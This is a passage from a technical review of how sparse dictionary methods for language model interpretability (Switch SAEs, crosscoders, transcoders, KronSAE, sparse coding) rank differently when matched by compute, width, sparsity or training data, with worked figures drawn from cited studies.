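| 3 | 2 | 24,000 | B | 4,000 | 8,000 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 48,000 | B | 4,000 | 16,000 | B |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 6,000 | A | 48,000 | 24,000 | B |
| 1/4 | 1/8 | 1,500 | A | 48,000 | 6,000 | A |

When c is 3 and g is 2, each of B's features is worth two of A's but takes three times the compute, so B wins only when the number of features is matched. When c is 1/4 and g is 1/2, each of B's features is worth half of one of A's but takes a quarter of the compute, so B wins only when compute is matched. Crosscoders, which need more compute than SAEs, could show the first pattern, and Switch SAEs, which need less, could show the second.

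Readers can apply the condition to published results. If B won at equal width, they can look for the width at which A matches B's score and divide it by B's width to get g. If g is less than c, A wins at equal compute.

The same algebra works with parameters in place of width. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained language models that pass text through a shared block of layers several times. With four passes, a looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. So g is about 580/410, or 1.4, and c is about 1,000/410, or 2.4. The looped model wins at equal parameters and should lose at equal compute, which it did. Across six compute budgets, its prediction error was 0.05 to 0.08 nats (the standard unit for this error) higher than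 the ordinary model's, even with the best balance of model size and data for each design.

Changing a method can change g and c by different amounts. Schwethelm's group tried a shortcut that saves roughly 30% of the training compute per token by skipping part of the backward pass. The looped models then did better at equal compute, although each extra pass through the block contributed less than before. The group's formula implies that g fell by about 6% for four passes, much less than c. The shortcut is therefore worth adopting when training compute is held fixed, even though it made looping itself less effective.

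Adding connections between the passes raised g by about a fifth. With two passes, the looped model then matched or beat the ordinary one at some compute budgets. But Schwethelm's group added the connections only to the looped models, and the ordinary model might get part of the same gain from them.

Other pairs of resources can produce the same conflict. *Training Non-Differentiable Networks via Optimal Transport* (Le, 2026) compared two ways of training networks without gradients, both of which test many altered copies of the network before each update. On one task, Le's method, PolyStep, led the older OpenAI-ES by 6.6 percentage points when the budget was counted in updates. When both could test 42 million copies, PolyStep trailed by 0.54 points. Researchers who compare attacks similarly disagree over whether to count queries or FLOPs.

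### When the exchange rate or the advantage changes with scale

The value of g may depend on the size of the dictionary, in which case the condition applies separately at each size. Suppose c stays at 3 while g rises from 2 in small dictionaries to 4 in large ones. B wins at equal width at every size. At equal compute, A wins until g reaches 3, where the methods tie, and B wins at larger sizes, so the choice of resource no longer changes the winner for large dictionaries. If g instead falls from 2 to 1/2, A wins at equal compute at every size and also wins at equal width once g drops below 1. Two studies that match the same resource can therefore disagree because they used dictionaries of different sizes.

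A method's share of total compute can also change with model size. In Yin and Rush's experiments, scoring about 100 million tokens of examples by gradient took the same compute whatever the size of the model they later trained. That was nearly twice the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model once on all of those tokens, but only about a sixth of the compute needed for a 70-billion-parameter model. At equal total compute, selection methods that used less compute won at 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the gradient method overtook them at 70 billion. Yin and Rush's fitted curves put the crossover at about 70 billion, ten times the size of the model that did the scoring, but the exact point is uncertain because they tested no model between 13 and 70 billion.

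Other rankings look more stable. Schwethelm's group fitted its formula separately to the lower and higher compute budgets and found that the value of an extra pass barely changed. It then trained a looped and an ordinary model with about 20 times the largest compute budget in the main experiment. The looped model trailed by 0.061 nats, within the earlier range.

Building interpretability into a model may carry a similarly steady penalty. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary models with models that route their predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts. They found a small penalty that stayed fixed across a thousandfold range of training compute. The work comes from Guide Labs, the company that developed the method. The added layer holds 4% of the parameters in the company's 8-billion-parameter model and would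 hold less than 1% in the largest models if built the same way.

Even the measured size of an advantage depends on which model's score the calculation starts from. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary language models, which predict one token after another, with diffusion models, which learn to restore corrupted text. One calculation starts from a diffusion model's score and measures how much compute an ordinary model needs to match it. The other starts from an ordinary model's score and estimates how much compute a diffusion model would need, often by extrapolating beyond the tested budgets. The second figure shrinks as budgets grow, because the diffusion models improve slightly faster. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the two calculations differed by up to 22%, although they ranked the diffusion models in the same order.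 A figure such as "four times the compute" is therefore hard to use unless researchers also report the score and budget at which they measured it.

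## Sparse dictionaries at equal compute and at equal size

Two 2024 comparisons of sparse dictionaries each had a different winner at equal compute than at equal dictionary size. Switch SAEs need less compute but more features to perform equally well, while crosscoders need fewer features but more compute.

### How a Switch SAE routes its inputs

The router in a Switch SAE sends each activation to one of N experts, each a small TopK SAE. It multiplies the activation by a small matrix to score each expert, then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Only the expert with the highest probability runs. That expert reconstructs the activation from its k strongest features, and the Switch SAE multiplies the reconstruction by the expert's probability. Because this probability changes smoothly with the router's parameters, training can adjust the router along with the experts.

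A router could learn to send almost all activations to a few experts and leave the rest idle. Mudide and colleagues discourage this with a penalty of N × Σ fᵢPᵢ for N experts. Here fᵢ is the share of activations sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to it. The penalty is lowest when all experts get equal shares.

The group tested Switch SAEs at equal FLOPs and at equal width. To match FLOPs, it gave the TopK SAE and each Switch SAE expert 24,576 features. Switch SAEs with 2, 4 and 8 experts therefore had up to 196,608 features in total, but each activation passed through only one expert's 24,576. To match width, it gave every SAE 24,576 features in total and divided those of the Switch SAEs among 16, 32, 64 or 128 experts, which left as few as 192 per expert.

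In both settings, the number of active features ranged from 8 to 128. The group measured reconstruction error and how much worse the language model's predictions became when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. At equal FLOPs, the Switch SAEs beat the TopK SAE on both measures, and adding experts improved them further. At equal width, they did worse than the TopK SAE on both measures but mostly beat two older designs, the ReLU and Gated SAEs.

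The reversal also appears when the number of experts is held fixed, so it can't be explained by the two settings having no expert count in common. The group trained Switch SAEs of many sizes with 8 experts and with 64, all with 32 active features, and both versions showed the reversal.

In that experiment, Switch SAEs often matched a TopK SAE's error with about a tenth of the compute. A 64-expert Switch SAE does roughly a 64th of the arithmetic of a TopK SAE of the same width. If it used a tenth of the compute over the same number of steps, it must have needed about six times as many features.

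The group's estimate that its 128-expert SAE uses up to 128 times fewer FLOPs per activation leaves out the router. By the group's own formula, one expert has about 295,000 parameters and the router has 98,000, so the saving is 96-fold. The router holds less than 0.3% of the SAE's parameters, but every activation uses the whole router and only one of the 128 experts.

Matching FLOPs also leaves memory unequal. The 8-expert SAE in the first setting has 302 million parameters, and the TopK SAE has 38 million. At 16 bytes per parameter for training, the 8-expert SAE needs 4.8 gigabytes and the TopK SAE needs 0.6.

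### Why splitting the dictionary wastes features

Suppose the router sends legal text to one expert and computer code to another. Both contain commas, so both experts would have to learn any comma feature, which a TopK SAE would learn only once. Mudide's group argues that some duplication is unavoidable, because no way of dividing the features among experts puts every pair of co-occurring features in the same expert.

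The group looked for duplicates by finding each feature's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. No feature in the TopK SAEs had a neighbour with similarity above 0.9, but 5 to 10% of features in the Switch SAEs did, and this share was smaller when more features were active.

Near-identical copies therefore take up at most about a tenth of the dictionary, far too little to explain the need for six times as many features. Looser overlap probably explains more of it, since the average similarity between neighbours also rose, and in a 16-expert SAE every pair of experts was more alike than random blocks of a TopK dictionary. Experts also have fewer features to choose from. With 128 experts, each picks the best 32 of 192, while a TopK SAE picks the best 32 of 24,576.

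Because of duplicates, anyone reading the features has to label the same concept several times. Duplicates could also make it harder to change a model's behaviour through its features, but the group did not test this.

The penalty for splitting the dictionary depends on where in the model the activations come from. The *residual stream* is the running total that each layer reads and adds to. Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Mudide's group trained SAEs of equal width on activations from all three, with 8 experts in the Switch SAE and 64 active features. The table gives the share of variance each SAE left unexplained, with TopK first and Switch second.

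| Model and layer | Residual stream | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 2 | 0.1% / 0.2% | 8.1% / 11.6% | 0.1% / 0.2% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 0.3% / 0.3% | 15.1% / 19.5% | 12.3% / 18.1% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 1.1% / 1.3% | 15.4% / 19.7% | 21.8% / 26.7% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 10 | 2.7% / 3.0% | 10.8% / 13.7% | 14.5% / 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 3.9% / 4.5% | – | – |

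The residual-stream gaps look negligible partly because both SAEs reconstruct that stream well. Relative to the TopK SAE's error, the Switch SAE left 11 to 18% more variance unexplained in the last three residual-stream rows, and 19 to 47% more in the attention and MLP outputs. The second range excludes the layer 2 MLP, where rounding hides the true ratio. Low reconstruction error also doesn't guarantee that an SAE preserves the language model's performance. In the layer 2 MLP, both SAEs explained at least 99.8% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 89% of the model's performance and the Switch SAE only 70%.

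A more basic objection to the win at equal FLOPs is that the dictionaries differ in width. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, consider it unfair to compare reconstruction error across widths. Unlike language models, which people train for their predictions, SAEs are trained for their features, and a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach. On this view, an 8-expert Switch SAE wins partly because it has eight times as many features.

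But users often want the extra features. The same group found that wider dictionaries also did better on most other tests, such as whether single features matched known concepts like sentiment. A team without enough compute to train a wide TopK SAE may reasonably prefer a wide Switch SAE, even if some of its features are duplicates.

### Crosscoders against one SAE per layer

A crosscoder reads a token's activations at several layers together and computes one strength for each feature. Each feature has a separate decoder direction for each layer, so the same feature can help rebuild the activations at every layer. In the preliminary Anthropic study *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) compared a crosscoder trained on all 18 layers of a language model with 18 separate SAEs. They used the same sparsity penalty for both methods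 and searched for the best number of features and training steps at each compute budget.

With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower *evaluation loss* (the sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty over all layers) than separate SAEs. Concepts often persist from layer to layer, and separate SAEs must relearn them at each layer. Lindsey's group gives a hypothetical example in which three concepts take up 13 features across separate SAEs but only three in an ideal crosscoder.

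At equal compute, the SAEs won. At large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice the FLOPs to reach the same loss.

These two results give a rough value for a crosscoder feature. Each one has 18 encoder directions and 18 decoder directions, where an SAE feature has one of each, so it takes 18 times as much compute per training step. If F crosscoder features match S SAE features in total, and both methods train for the same number of steps, then:

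18F = 2S, so S = 9F

The SAEs therefore needed about nine times as many features as the crosscoder to match it. That ratio is above 1, so the crosscoder wins at equal size, but below 18, so it loses at equal compute. This is the reversal condition from the previous section, with c = 18 and g = 9. For example, a crosscoder with 100,000 features would match 18 SAEs with 50,000 each.

The figure of nine depends on the crosscoder and the SAEs training for the same number of steps. If the crosscoder trained for 1.5 times as many, each of its features would take as much training compute as 13.5 SAE features. Unequal training is plausible, because Gao's group found that wider SAEs on GPT-2 small needed more tokens to converge, with the number growing roughly as width to the power 0.6. If crosscoders followed the same rule, the figure would be nearer twelve.

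The 18-fold compute figure also covers only the dictionary's own arithmetic. Both methods need activations from every layer, so with equal amounts of text, collecting them adds the same compute to each method and reduces the crosscoder's twofold disadvantage.

The crosscoder won again, by a large margin at matched training compute, when Lindsey's group measured sparsity over the whole model. The evaluation loss penalizes a feature for every layer it writes to, but here the group plotted reconstruction error against the total number of active features, adding up the counts from all 18 SAEs. A concept that persists through the whole model then counts once for the crosscoder and up to 18 times for the SAEs. This is not a second ranking reversal, because the metric changed. The result matters most to someone who wants a short description of the whole model, while someone studying a single layer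 has more reason to use the evaluation loss.

Researchers could in principle get the same short description by training separate SAEs and grouping features that respond to the same inputs, but Lindsey's group expects this to be hard because SAE training is partly random.

### What sparse kernels would change

Lindsey's group tried to make crosscoders more compute-efficient by limiting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, but this didn't help. The loss changed steadily as the window grew from one layer to all 18, so no small window gave most of the benefit. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full one with the same FLOPs.

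In the *weakly causal* version, each feature reads from one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. This version needed three to four times as many features as the full crosscoder. It was slightly more compute-efficient than the full crosscoder and slightly less compute-efficient than separate SAEs.

But those counts assume dense arithmetic. The group notes that sparse kernels would help the weakly causal version most and might let it beat separate SAEs on FLOPs. The table shows why, assuming the features are spread evenly over the 18 layers. Its last two columns give compute per feature relative to an SAE.

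| Dictionary | Encoder directions per feature | Decoder directions per feature | All training arithmetic, dense | Encoder's forward pass only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 separate SAEs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weakly causal crosscoder | 1 | 9.5 on average | 5.25 | 1 |
| Full crosscoder | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With ideal sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass accounts for nearly all the remaining compute. The weakly causal crosscoder then uses about as much compute per feature as an SAE, and the full crosscoder still uses 18 times as much.

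If a full crosscoder feature is worth nine SAE features, a weakly causal one is worth between 2.25 and 3. Dense training would then take 1.8 to 2.3 times the SAEs' compute, which is close to what the group observed. With ideal kernels, it would take between a third and just under half of the SAEs' compute, and the weakly causal crosscoder would beat the SAEs both at equal features and at equal compute. This is a best case because it assumes that few features are active from the first training step and that the ninefold estimate is correct.

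### Giving the baseline more features

A researcher can sometimes avoid this conflict by giving the older method extra features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, where the newer design needed more compute per training step.

The standard SAE of the time kept features sparse by penalising the sum of their strengths, which also pushed the strengths of active features below their proper values. A *Gated SAE* uses one part of the encoder to decide which features are active and another to estimate how strong they are, and it penalises only the first. The two parts share most of their weights, so the design adds only two parameters per feature. The on-or-off decision blocks the gradients needed for training, so a second reconstruction task is added. This task runs the decoder a second time, which raises the compute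 for a training step by up to 50%.

To match the Gated SAE's training compute, Rajamanoharan's group gave the standard SAE 50% more features. The Gated SAE still reconstructed better at any given sparsity, in models ranging from a one-layer transformer to one with 7 billion parameters. It typically needed about half as many active features to reach similar reconstruction quality.

The Gated SAE won with two thirds as many features as the standard SAE, so it should also win at equal width, as long as a narrower standard SAE does no better than a wide one. This argument works only when the new method wins. If the Gated SAE had lost, readers could not have told whether its design was worse or its dictionary was too small.

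The extra features may even overcompensate. Rajamanoharan's group observed that total training time usually rises by much less than 50%, because much of that time is spent generating activations or reading them from disk. A comparison at equal training time would therefore give the standard SAE fewer extra features.

Other comparisons did not make this adjustment. In the equal-FLOP tests by Mudide's group, the Gated SAE had as many features as the TopK SAE, so it may have used up to 1.5 times the training compute. It still lost to the Switch SAEs, and correcting for the extra compute would widen the gap. Gao's group compared TopK and Gated SAEs with 32,768 features each and found them about equal. If a Gated training step does take more compute, this result favours TopK at equal compute, although Gao's training recipe also includes an extra reconstruction task.

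### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Since 2025, much of this debate has been about transcoders for MLPs. A per-layer transcoder models one MLP, while the features of a cross-layer transcoder also write to later layers, as do those of the weakly causal crosscoder.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used both cross-layer and per-layer transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how features influence one another and the model's output on a given prompt. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features instead of starting at reconstruction errors. At 10 million features each, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. On a more lenient score that gives partial credit, they were almost level, at 0.80 and 0.78. The average path from prompt to output was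 shorter with the cross-layer transcoder, at 2.3 steps against 3.7.

This comparison matched the number of features but not the number of parameters. The model had 17 MLPs, so a cross-layer feature had nine decoder directions on average and about five times the parameters of a per-layer feature. The ratio grows with depth. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, Ameisen's group estimated that training 2 million cross-layer features on a billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. By the usual formula, the same number of per-layer features would take about a seventh of that.

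The group therefore also compared the two at equal training compute. The cross-layer transcoder did better on some metrics and about as well on others, even without sparse kernels. Each of its features takes more compute to train, but it needs far fewer of them. On these metrics, matching compute instead of the number of features reduced its lead but did not reverse it.

Later in 2025, researchers from several organisations repeated the comparison on GPT-2 and a small Llama model. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, they found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better than per-layer ones even with equal numbers of parameters, though not dramatically. They also tried a weight-sharing design that can run with the same FLOPs as per-layer transcoders of equal width. This design only matched per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, unless the researchers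 added a direct linear connection from input to output.

A shorter path can be less accurate. On a prompt about capital cities, the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features at the first layer. Ameisen's group points out that the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a one-week project in which cross-layer transcoders learned features that skipped real steps of a computation. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, because skipping a step reduces the number of active features. Some of the cross-layer transcoders' advantage at equal sparsity may therefore come from leaving out steps that the model takes.

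The 2026 comparisons have mostly matched sparsity or width. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same billion tokens, with the same number of features per layer and nearly the same number of active features. They did not match parameters. Cross-layer transcoders disturbed the language model's predictions less in all eight models tested, by about 11% on average. But they took three to four times as long to train as SAEs, which have the same number of weight matrices as per-layer transcoders. These results favour cross-layer transcoders at equal width but don't show which kind is better at equal training time, because a per-layer transcoder could use the extra hours for more features or more data.

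When a dictionary covers many layers, "equal active features" can mean an equal number in each layer or an equal total. Zhuo and colleagues allowed 360 active features per token across 36 layers, either as 10 in every layer or as a shared pool. With 10 in each, the unexplained variance ranged from under 4% in the last layer to over 40% in some middle layers. With the shared pool, the hard layers got up to 14 features and the last layer got fewer than one on average, and reconstruction improved in 27 of the 36 layers. A comparison that fixes the number in each layer would miss this gain.

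Researchers have also begun to test when sparse kernels save time. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on a Llama model with about a billion parameters. The transcoder's dictionary had 65,536 features per layer, 32 times the width of the activations. At that width, sparse decoding became faster than dense decoding once fewer than about 100 features were active, which happened within the first third of training. With a dictionary only 8 times as wide as the activations, sparse decoding was faster only when fewer than about 20 features were active.

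At these thresholds, sparse decoding does several hundred times less arithmetic than dense decoding but takes just as long. According to the joint report from 2025, this is likely because a sparse kernel spends nearly all its time fetching decoder directions from memory and can't reuse them across tokens as dense multiplication can. A cross-layer transcoder could therefore easily beat per-layer ones at equal FLOPs and still lose at equal training time, especially with a narrow dictionary.

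## Interpretability methods compared by sparsity, data and running cost

Two sparse dictionaries with equal compute or equal width can still differ in how many features they activate, how much data they were trained on and how much arithmetic they need for each new input. Each of these differences can also change which dictionary looks better.

### Matching L0

Activating more features makes reconstruction easier, so most papers compare SAE designs at equal L0, usually by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 for each design. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training every design at several L0 values between 20 and 200. Many scores correlate so strongly with sparsity that a new design can look better only because its L0 differs from the baseline's.

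SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty only come close to a chosen L0. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore fitted a curve to the scores of JumpReLU SAEs and read off its value at L0s of 32, 50 and 64. JumpReLU explained slightly more variance than TopK at an L0 of 32 (81.3% against 80.9%) and less at 64 (84.4% against 85.2%). This reversal is not reliable, because two runs of a Gated SAE in the same study differed by 1.75 percentage points, of which the small difference in their L0 would explain only about half a point.

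Plots of this kind treat every reasonably low L0 as equally valid. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that this is a mistake. Their smallest demonstration uses artificial activations built from five known features, with two active on average. One feature tends to appear alongside each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. The researchers then started another SAE at the correct solution but with an L0 of 1.8, and training mixed part of the first feature into the directions for the other four. An SAE allowed too few active features per input has to leave something out, and blending in a feature's usual companion lowers the average error.

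In a larger test with 50 known features, 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. A comparison matched at that L0 would therefore favor the trained SAE, even though its dictionary is wrong.

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used *sparse probing*, which tests whether a handful of features is enough to recognise a labelled concept. For SAEs with 32,768 features on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a measure that needs no labels, based on how much feature directions overlap with a typical activation. Most clean directions should have almost no overlap, and the overlap rises sharply when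 L0 is too low. On Gemma the measure stayed nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it is better at ruling out a low L0 than at finding the best one.

Matching designs at a low L0 can also hide a difference between them. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which picks the strongest features across a batch of inputs, behaved similarly at low L0. At high L0, JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing, possibly because each of its features has its own threshold.

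The artificial activations are sums of fixed feature directions, which real activations may not be. Still, the result is evidence against using reconstruction at low L0 as the only test of a design. A safer comparison covers L0 values well above 100 and includes a test based on known concepts.

### SAEBench across sparsity, width and training data

SAEBench lets us check many of these effects at once. Karvonen's group trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features and target L0s from 20 to 640. Every SAE for a given language model was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The table shows the top performers among the widest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

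| Test | What it measures | Leader at commonly used L0s |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model predicts text from the reconstruction | BatchTopK, then TopK (L0 below 100) |
| Sparse probing | Whether one feature identifies a labelled concept | Matryoshka |
| Absorption | Whether a general feature, such as "starts with S", misses words that narrower features have taken over | Matryoshka |
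| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from using an unwanted cue, such as gender | Matryoshka |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one concept's features leaves other concepts intact | Matryoshka |
| RAVEL | Whether editing features changes one fact about a city or person without changing others | Matryoshka |

The rows differ in the metric used. The metric also changes the ranking of lower-placed methods. An SAE trained with P-annealing, a modified sparsity penalty, consistently beat the Gated SAE on absorption but lost to it on loss recovered.

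Raising L0 while keeping the metric fixed changes the budget. On loss recovered, most designs became about equal between L0s of 100 and 500, with P-annealing and the older ReLU design still behind. Above 200, Matryoshka often lost its lead on the concept tests. On sparse probing, the widest ReLU SAEs scored best at L0s above 200, although ReLU was among the weakest designs on most other tests. This ranking reversal is weak because sparse probing is noisy and all the scores fell within a narrow range.

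Widening the dictionary mostly changed the size of Matryoshka's lead. Absorption got worse for every design as dictionaries grew, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal got worse for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka. Loss recovered rose with width for every design.

These SAEs were trained on equal amounts of data, so the widest used about 16 times the FLOPs of the narrowest. A smaller compute budget therefore can't explain why the wide ones did worse at separating concepts, but too little training might, because wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. However, the wide Matryoshka SAEs were trained on the same tokens and improved, so undertraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

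When the methods were trained on equal data, Matryoshka also got more training time than its rivals. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond SAEs* that a Matryoshka training step took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long per token as a BatchTopK step, so BatchTopK could process proportionally more text in the same training time. The extra text would probably not be enough for BatchTopK to overtake Matryoshka on absorption or spurious correlation removal, where Karvonen's group put Matryoshka's lead at 30 to 40%.

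The evidence on training data is more limited, because the group tested intermediate versions of only two designs, TopK and ReLU, each with about 16,000 features. Many scores reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens and then rose slowly. This suggests that modest differences in data matter little with that many features, but results from two designs can't show whether the order of all seven changes with the amount of data. The intermediate versions also came from one long run whose learning rate fell only in the last fifth, so they may understate what a run planned for 50 million tokens would achieve.

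Changing the language model had a larger effect. Matryoshka's lead on spurious correlation removal disappeared on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. Karvonen's group suspects that small models represent concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work.

### Correcting for dictionary size

Some scores rise with dictionary size even when the SAE has learned nothing. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, showed this with SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used bird photographs labelled with 312 attributes, such as a striped breast, and everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for the feature, or set of up to three features, whose activity best matched the presence of the label. They measured the match with F1, which combines the share of images picked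 out by the features that have the label with the share of labelled images that the features pick out.

An untrained SAE with random weights scored steadily higher as its dictionary grew from 128 to 4,096 features. A larger dictionary has more candidates, so the best one is more likely to match a label by chance. The group corrects for this by subtraction:

corrected score = F1 of the trained SAE − F1 of an untrained SAE of the same size

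Subtracting the same baseline from every design does not change their ranking at a given size. The correction matters when the designs differ in size, as they do in many equal-compute comparisons.

After the correction, larger dictionaries did not always score higher, and the best design still depended on dictionary size. On CLIP's representations of the bird photographs, BatchTopK peaked at 512 features and Matryoshka at 256. TopK kept improving up to 2,048 and scored highest among large dictionaries. With DINOv2, JumpReLU had the highest score at 4,096.

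The peaks may depend as much on the data as on dictionary width. Larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed unseen bird photographs less accurately, which suggests that they had too little data for their size. On the larger and more varied set of everyday scenes, reconstruction kept improving as the dictionaries grew, and neither design had a clear peak.

Large dictionaries have another problem besides chance matches. Klotz's group made pairs of images that differed in one attribute and checked whether the matched features switched on or off accordingly. For TopK on the bird images, this score peaked early and then fell sharply, even while the corrected matching score was still rising. This result compares two metrics for a single method, so it doesn't show a ranking reversal.

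### Fewer projections than features

Dictionary size and parameter count usually rise together, because every feature has its own encoder and decoder directions. Kurochkin's group designed KronSAE to build features from pairs of encoder outputs, so the dictionary can grow without a matching rise in parameter count.

KronSAE divides its encoder into groups called heads. In one setting, each head computes four "base" numbers and four "extension" numbers from the activation. Each base number is paired with each extension number, giving 16 features. A feature can be active only if both of its numbers, u and v, are positive, and its strength is then √(uv). With 1,024 heads, the encoder computes 16,384 features from 8,192 projections. The usual TopK rule then keeps the strongest features.

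The decoder still has 16,384 directions, so this design halves the encoder's parameters but cuts the total by only a quarter. Matching total parameters would give KronSAE a third more features than TopK, while matching encoder arithmetic would give it about twice as many. People can't save effort by labelling the 8,192 projections instead of all 16,384 features, because a single projection can have several meanings. One base projection responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual themes, and only its combinations with extensions separated these meanings.

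With 250 million training tokens and equal dictionary sizes, KronSAE explained about as much variance as TopK. When methods are compared by encoder compute, the KronSAE paper reports that cutting encoder FLOPs by more than 40% lowered explained variance by less than 1%, and it describes KronSAE as matching strong baselines. The evidence on explained variance therefore shows no clear reversal in ranking between equal data and equal encoder compute.

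KronSAE's saving in encoder compute depends on how many base numbers and extensions each head has. A head with one base number and n extensions makes n features from n + 1 projections, so it uses slightly more encoder compute than TopK. In the reported experiments, KronSAE matched TopK in early and late layers when it used one base number per head, while the settings that saved parameters changed explained variance slightly. The percentage saved would be smaller still if the total included the decoder's compute during training and the compute used to collect activations.

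KronSAE also worked less well with JumpReLU than with TopK. At matched L0s of 32, 50 and 64, adding its encoder to JumpReLU lowered explained variance by 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points, but adding it to TopK made almost no difference.

### Spending more compute on each input

KronSAE reduces the compute an encoder needs, but there is also a case for using more. A standard SAE encoder finds the active features in one pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* proves that such an encoder can't always recover the correct features, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. Researchers can reduce this shortfall, called the *amortisation gap*, with a larger encoder or with sparse coding, which runs a separate search for each input.

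The paper tests these options on artificial data in which 16 known features, three active at a time, are compressed into eight numbers. In the first experiment, encoders were trained directly on the true feature strengths. The final correlation with those strengths was about 0.1 higher for an encoder with an extra layer of 1,024 units than for the SAE. The larger encoders also learned faster per training step. But they passed the SAE's final score only beyond a threshold of total FLOPs, which was about the same for every encoder size, so a larger encoder is the better choice only when the compute budget exceeds that threshold.

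When the methods had to learn the features as well as their strengths, sparse coding finished more than 10% ahead of the others at recovering the strengths. It used about as many FLOPs as an encoder with an extra layer of 256 units. But its score fell before it rose during training, so a comparison with a small training budget could have ranked it below the SAE.

This advantage did not carry over to a real language model, GPT-2 small, where each method was trained on 406 million tokens with 16,896 features. A language model then wrote a description of each sampled feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active. The median F1 for these predictions was 0.83 for the larger encoder and about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. According to the paper, its sparse coding may have been poorly tuned.

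That comparison matched data and dictionary size, but not compute. The larger encoder had a hidden layer of 8,448 units, so encoder and decoder together had about six times as many parameters as the SAE and, by the usual formula, took about six times as much compute to train. With the same compute, a standard SAE could have been about six times as wide or trained on about six times as much text, but the paper did not test either option.

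Choi's group returned to sparse coding in October 2026, this time because SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn different features, which makes any one SAE hard to trust. The group's method, ConSDL, has no encoder. For each input, it runs 30 steps of a standard search for a sparse set of features, then five more to correct their strengths, before updating the dictionary. It also discourages features that are active together from becoming nearly identical.

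The group trained ConSDL and six SAE designs on two image models and two language models, at three dictionary sizes and roughly matched L0s. ConSDL dictionaries were more consistent across training runs than the strongest rival on each measure, by 1.9% on average for feature directions and 13.3% for feature strengths. ConSDL kept its overall lead as dictionaries grew, with its largest gains at the largest size. It did not lead overall on sparse probing, where it had the best score or tied for it in two of eight comparisons and trailed the leader by at most 0.04 in the rest.

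Those gains in consistency took much more compute. The table gives millions of FLOPs per token for Pythia-160M, excluding the language model's own forward pass. MP-SAE, a rival design, picks features one at a time, each chosen to explain what the previous ones left unexplained.

| Method | Training, 3,072 features | Training, 12,288 features | Use, 3,072 features (L0 32) | Use, 12,288 features (L0 128) |
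|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU or TopK SAE | 28 | 113 | 5 | 19 |
| MP-SAE | 288 | 1,151 | 302 | 4,832 |
| ConSDL | 339 | 1,397 | 326 | 1,302 |

ConSDL takes more compute to train than MP-SAE at every dictionary size. To run, MP-SAE needs slightly less compute than ConSDL at the smallest size and nearly four times as much at the largest. This change comes from L0, which rose along with dictionary size. MP-SAE searches the whole dictionary once for each feature it picks, so its running compute is proportional to dictionary size times L0. ConSDL always runs the same number of steps, so its running compute depends only on dictionary size. Based on the figures in the table, the two methods need equal compute to run at an L0 of about 35, whatever the dictionary size. With 12,288 features and an L0 of 32, MP-SAE would need about 1,208 million FLOPs, still slightly less than ConSDL.

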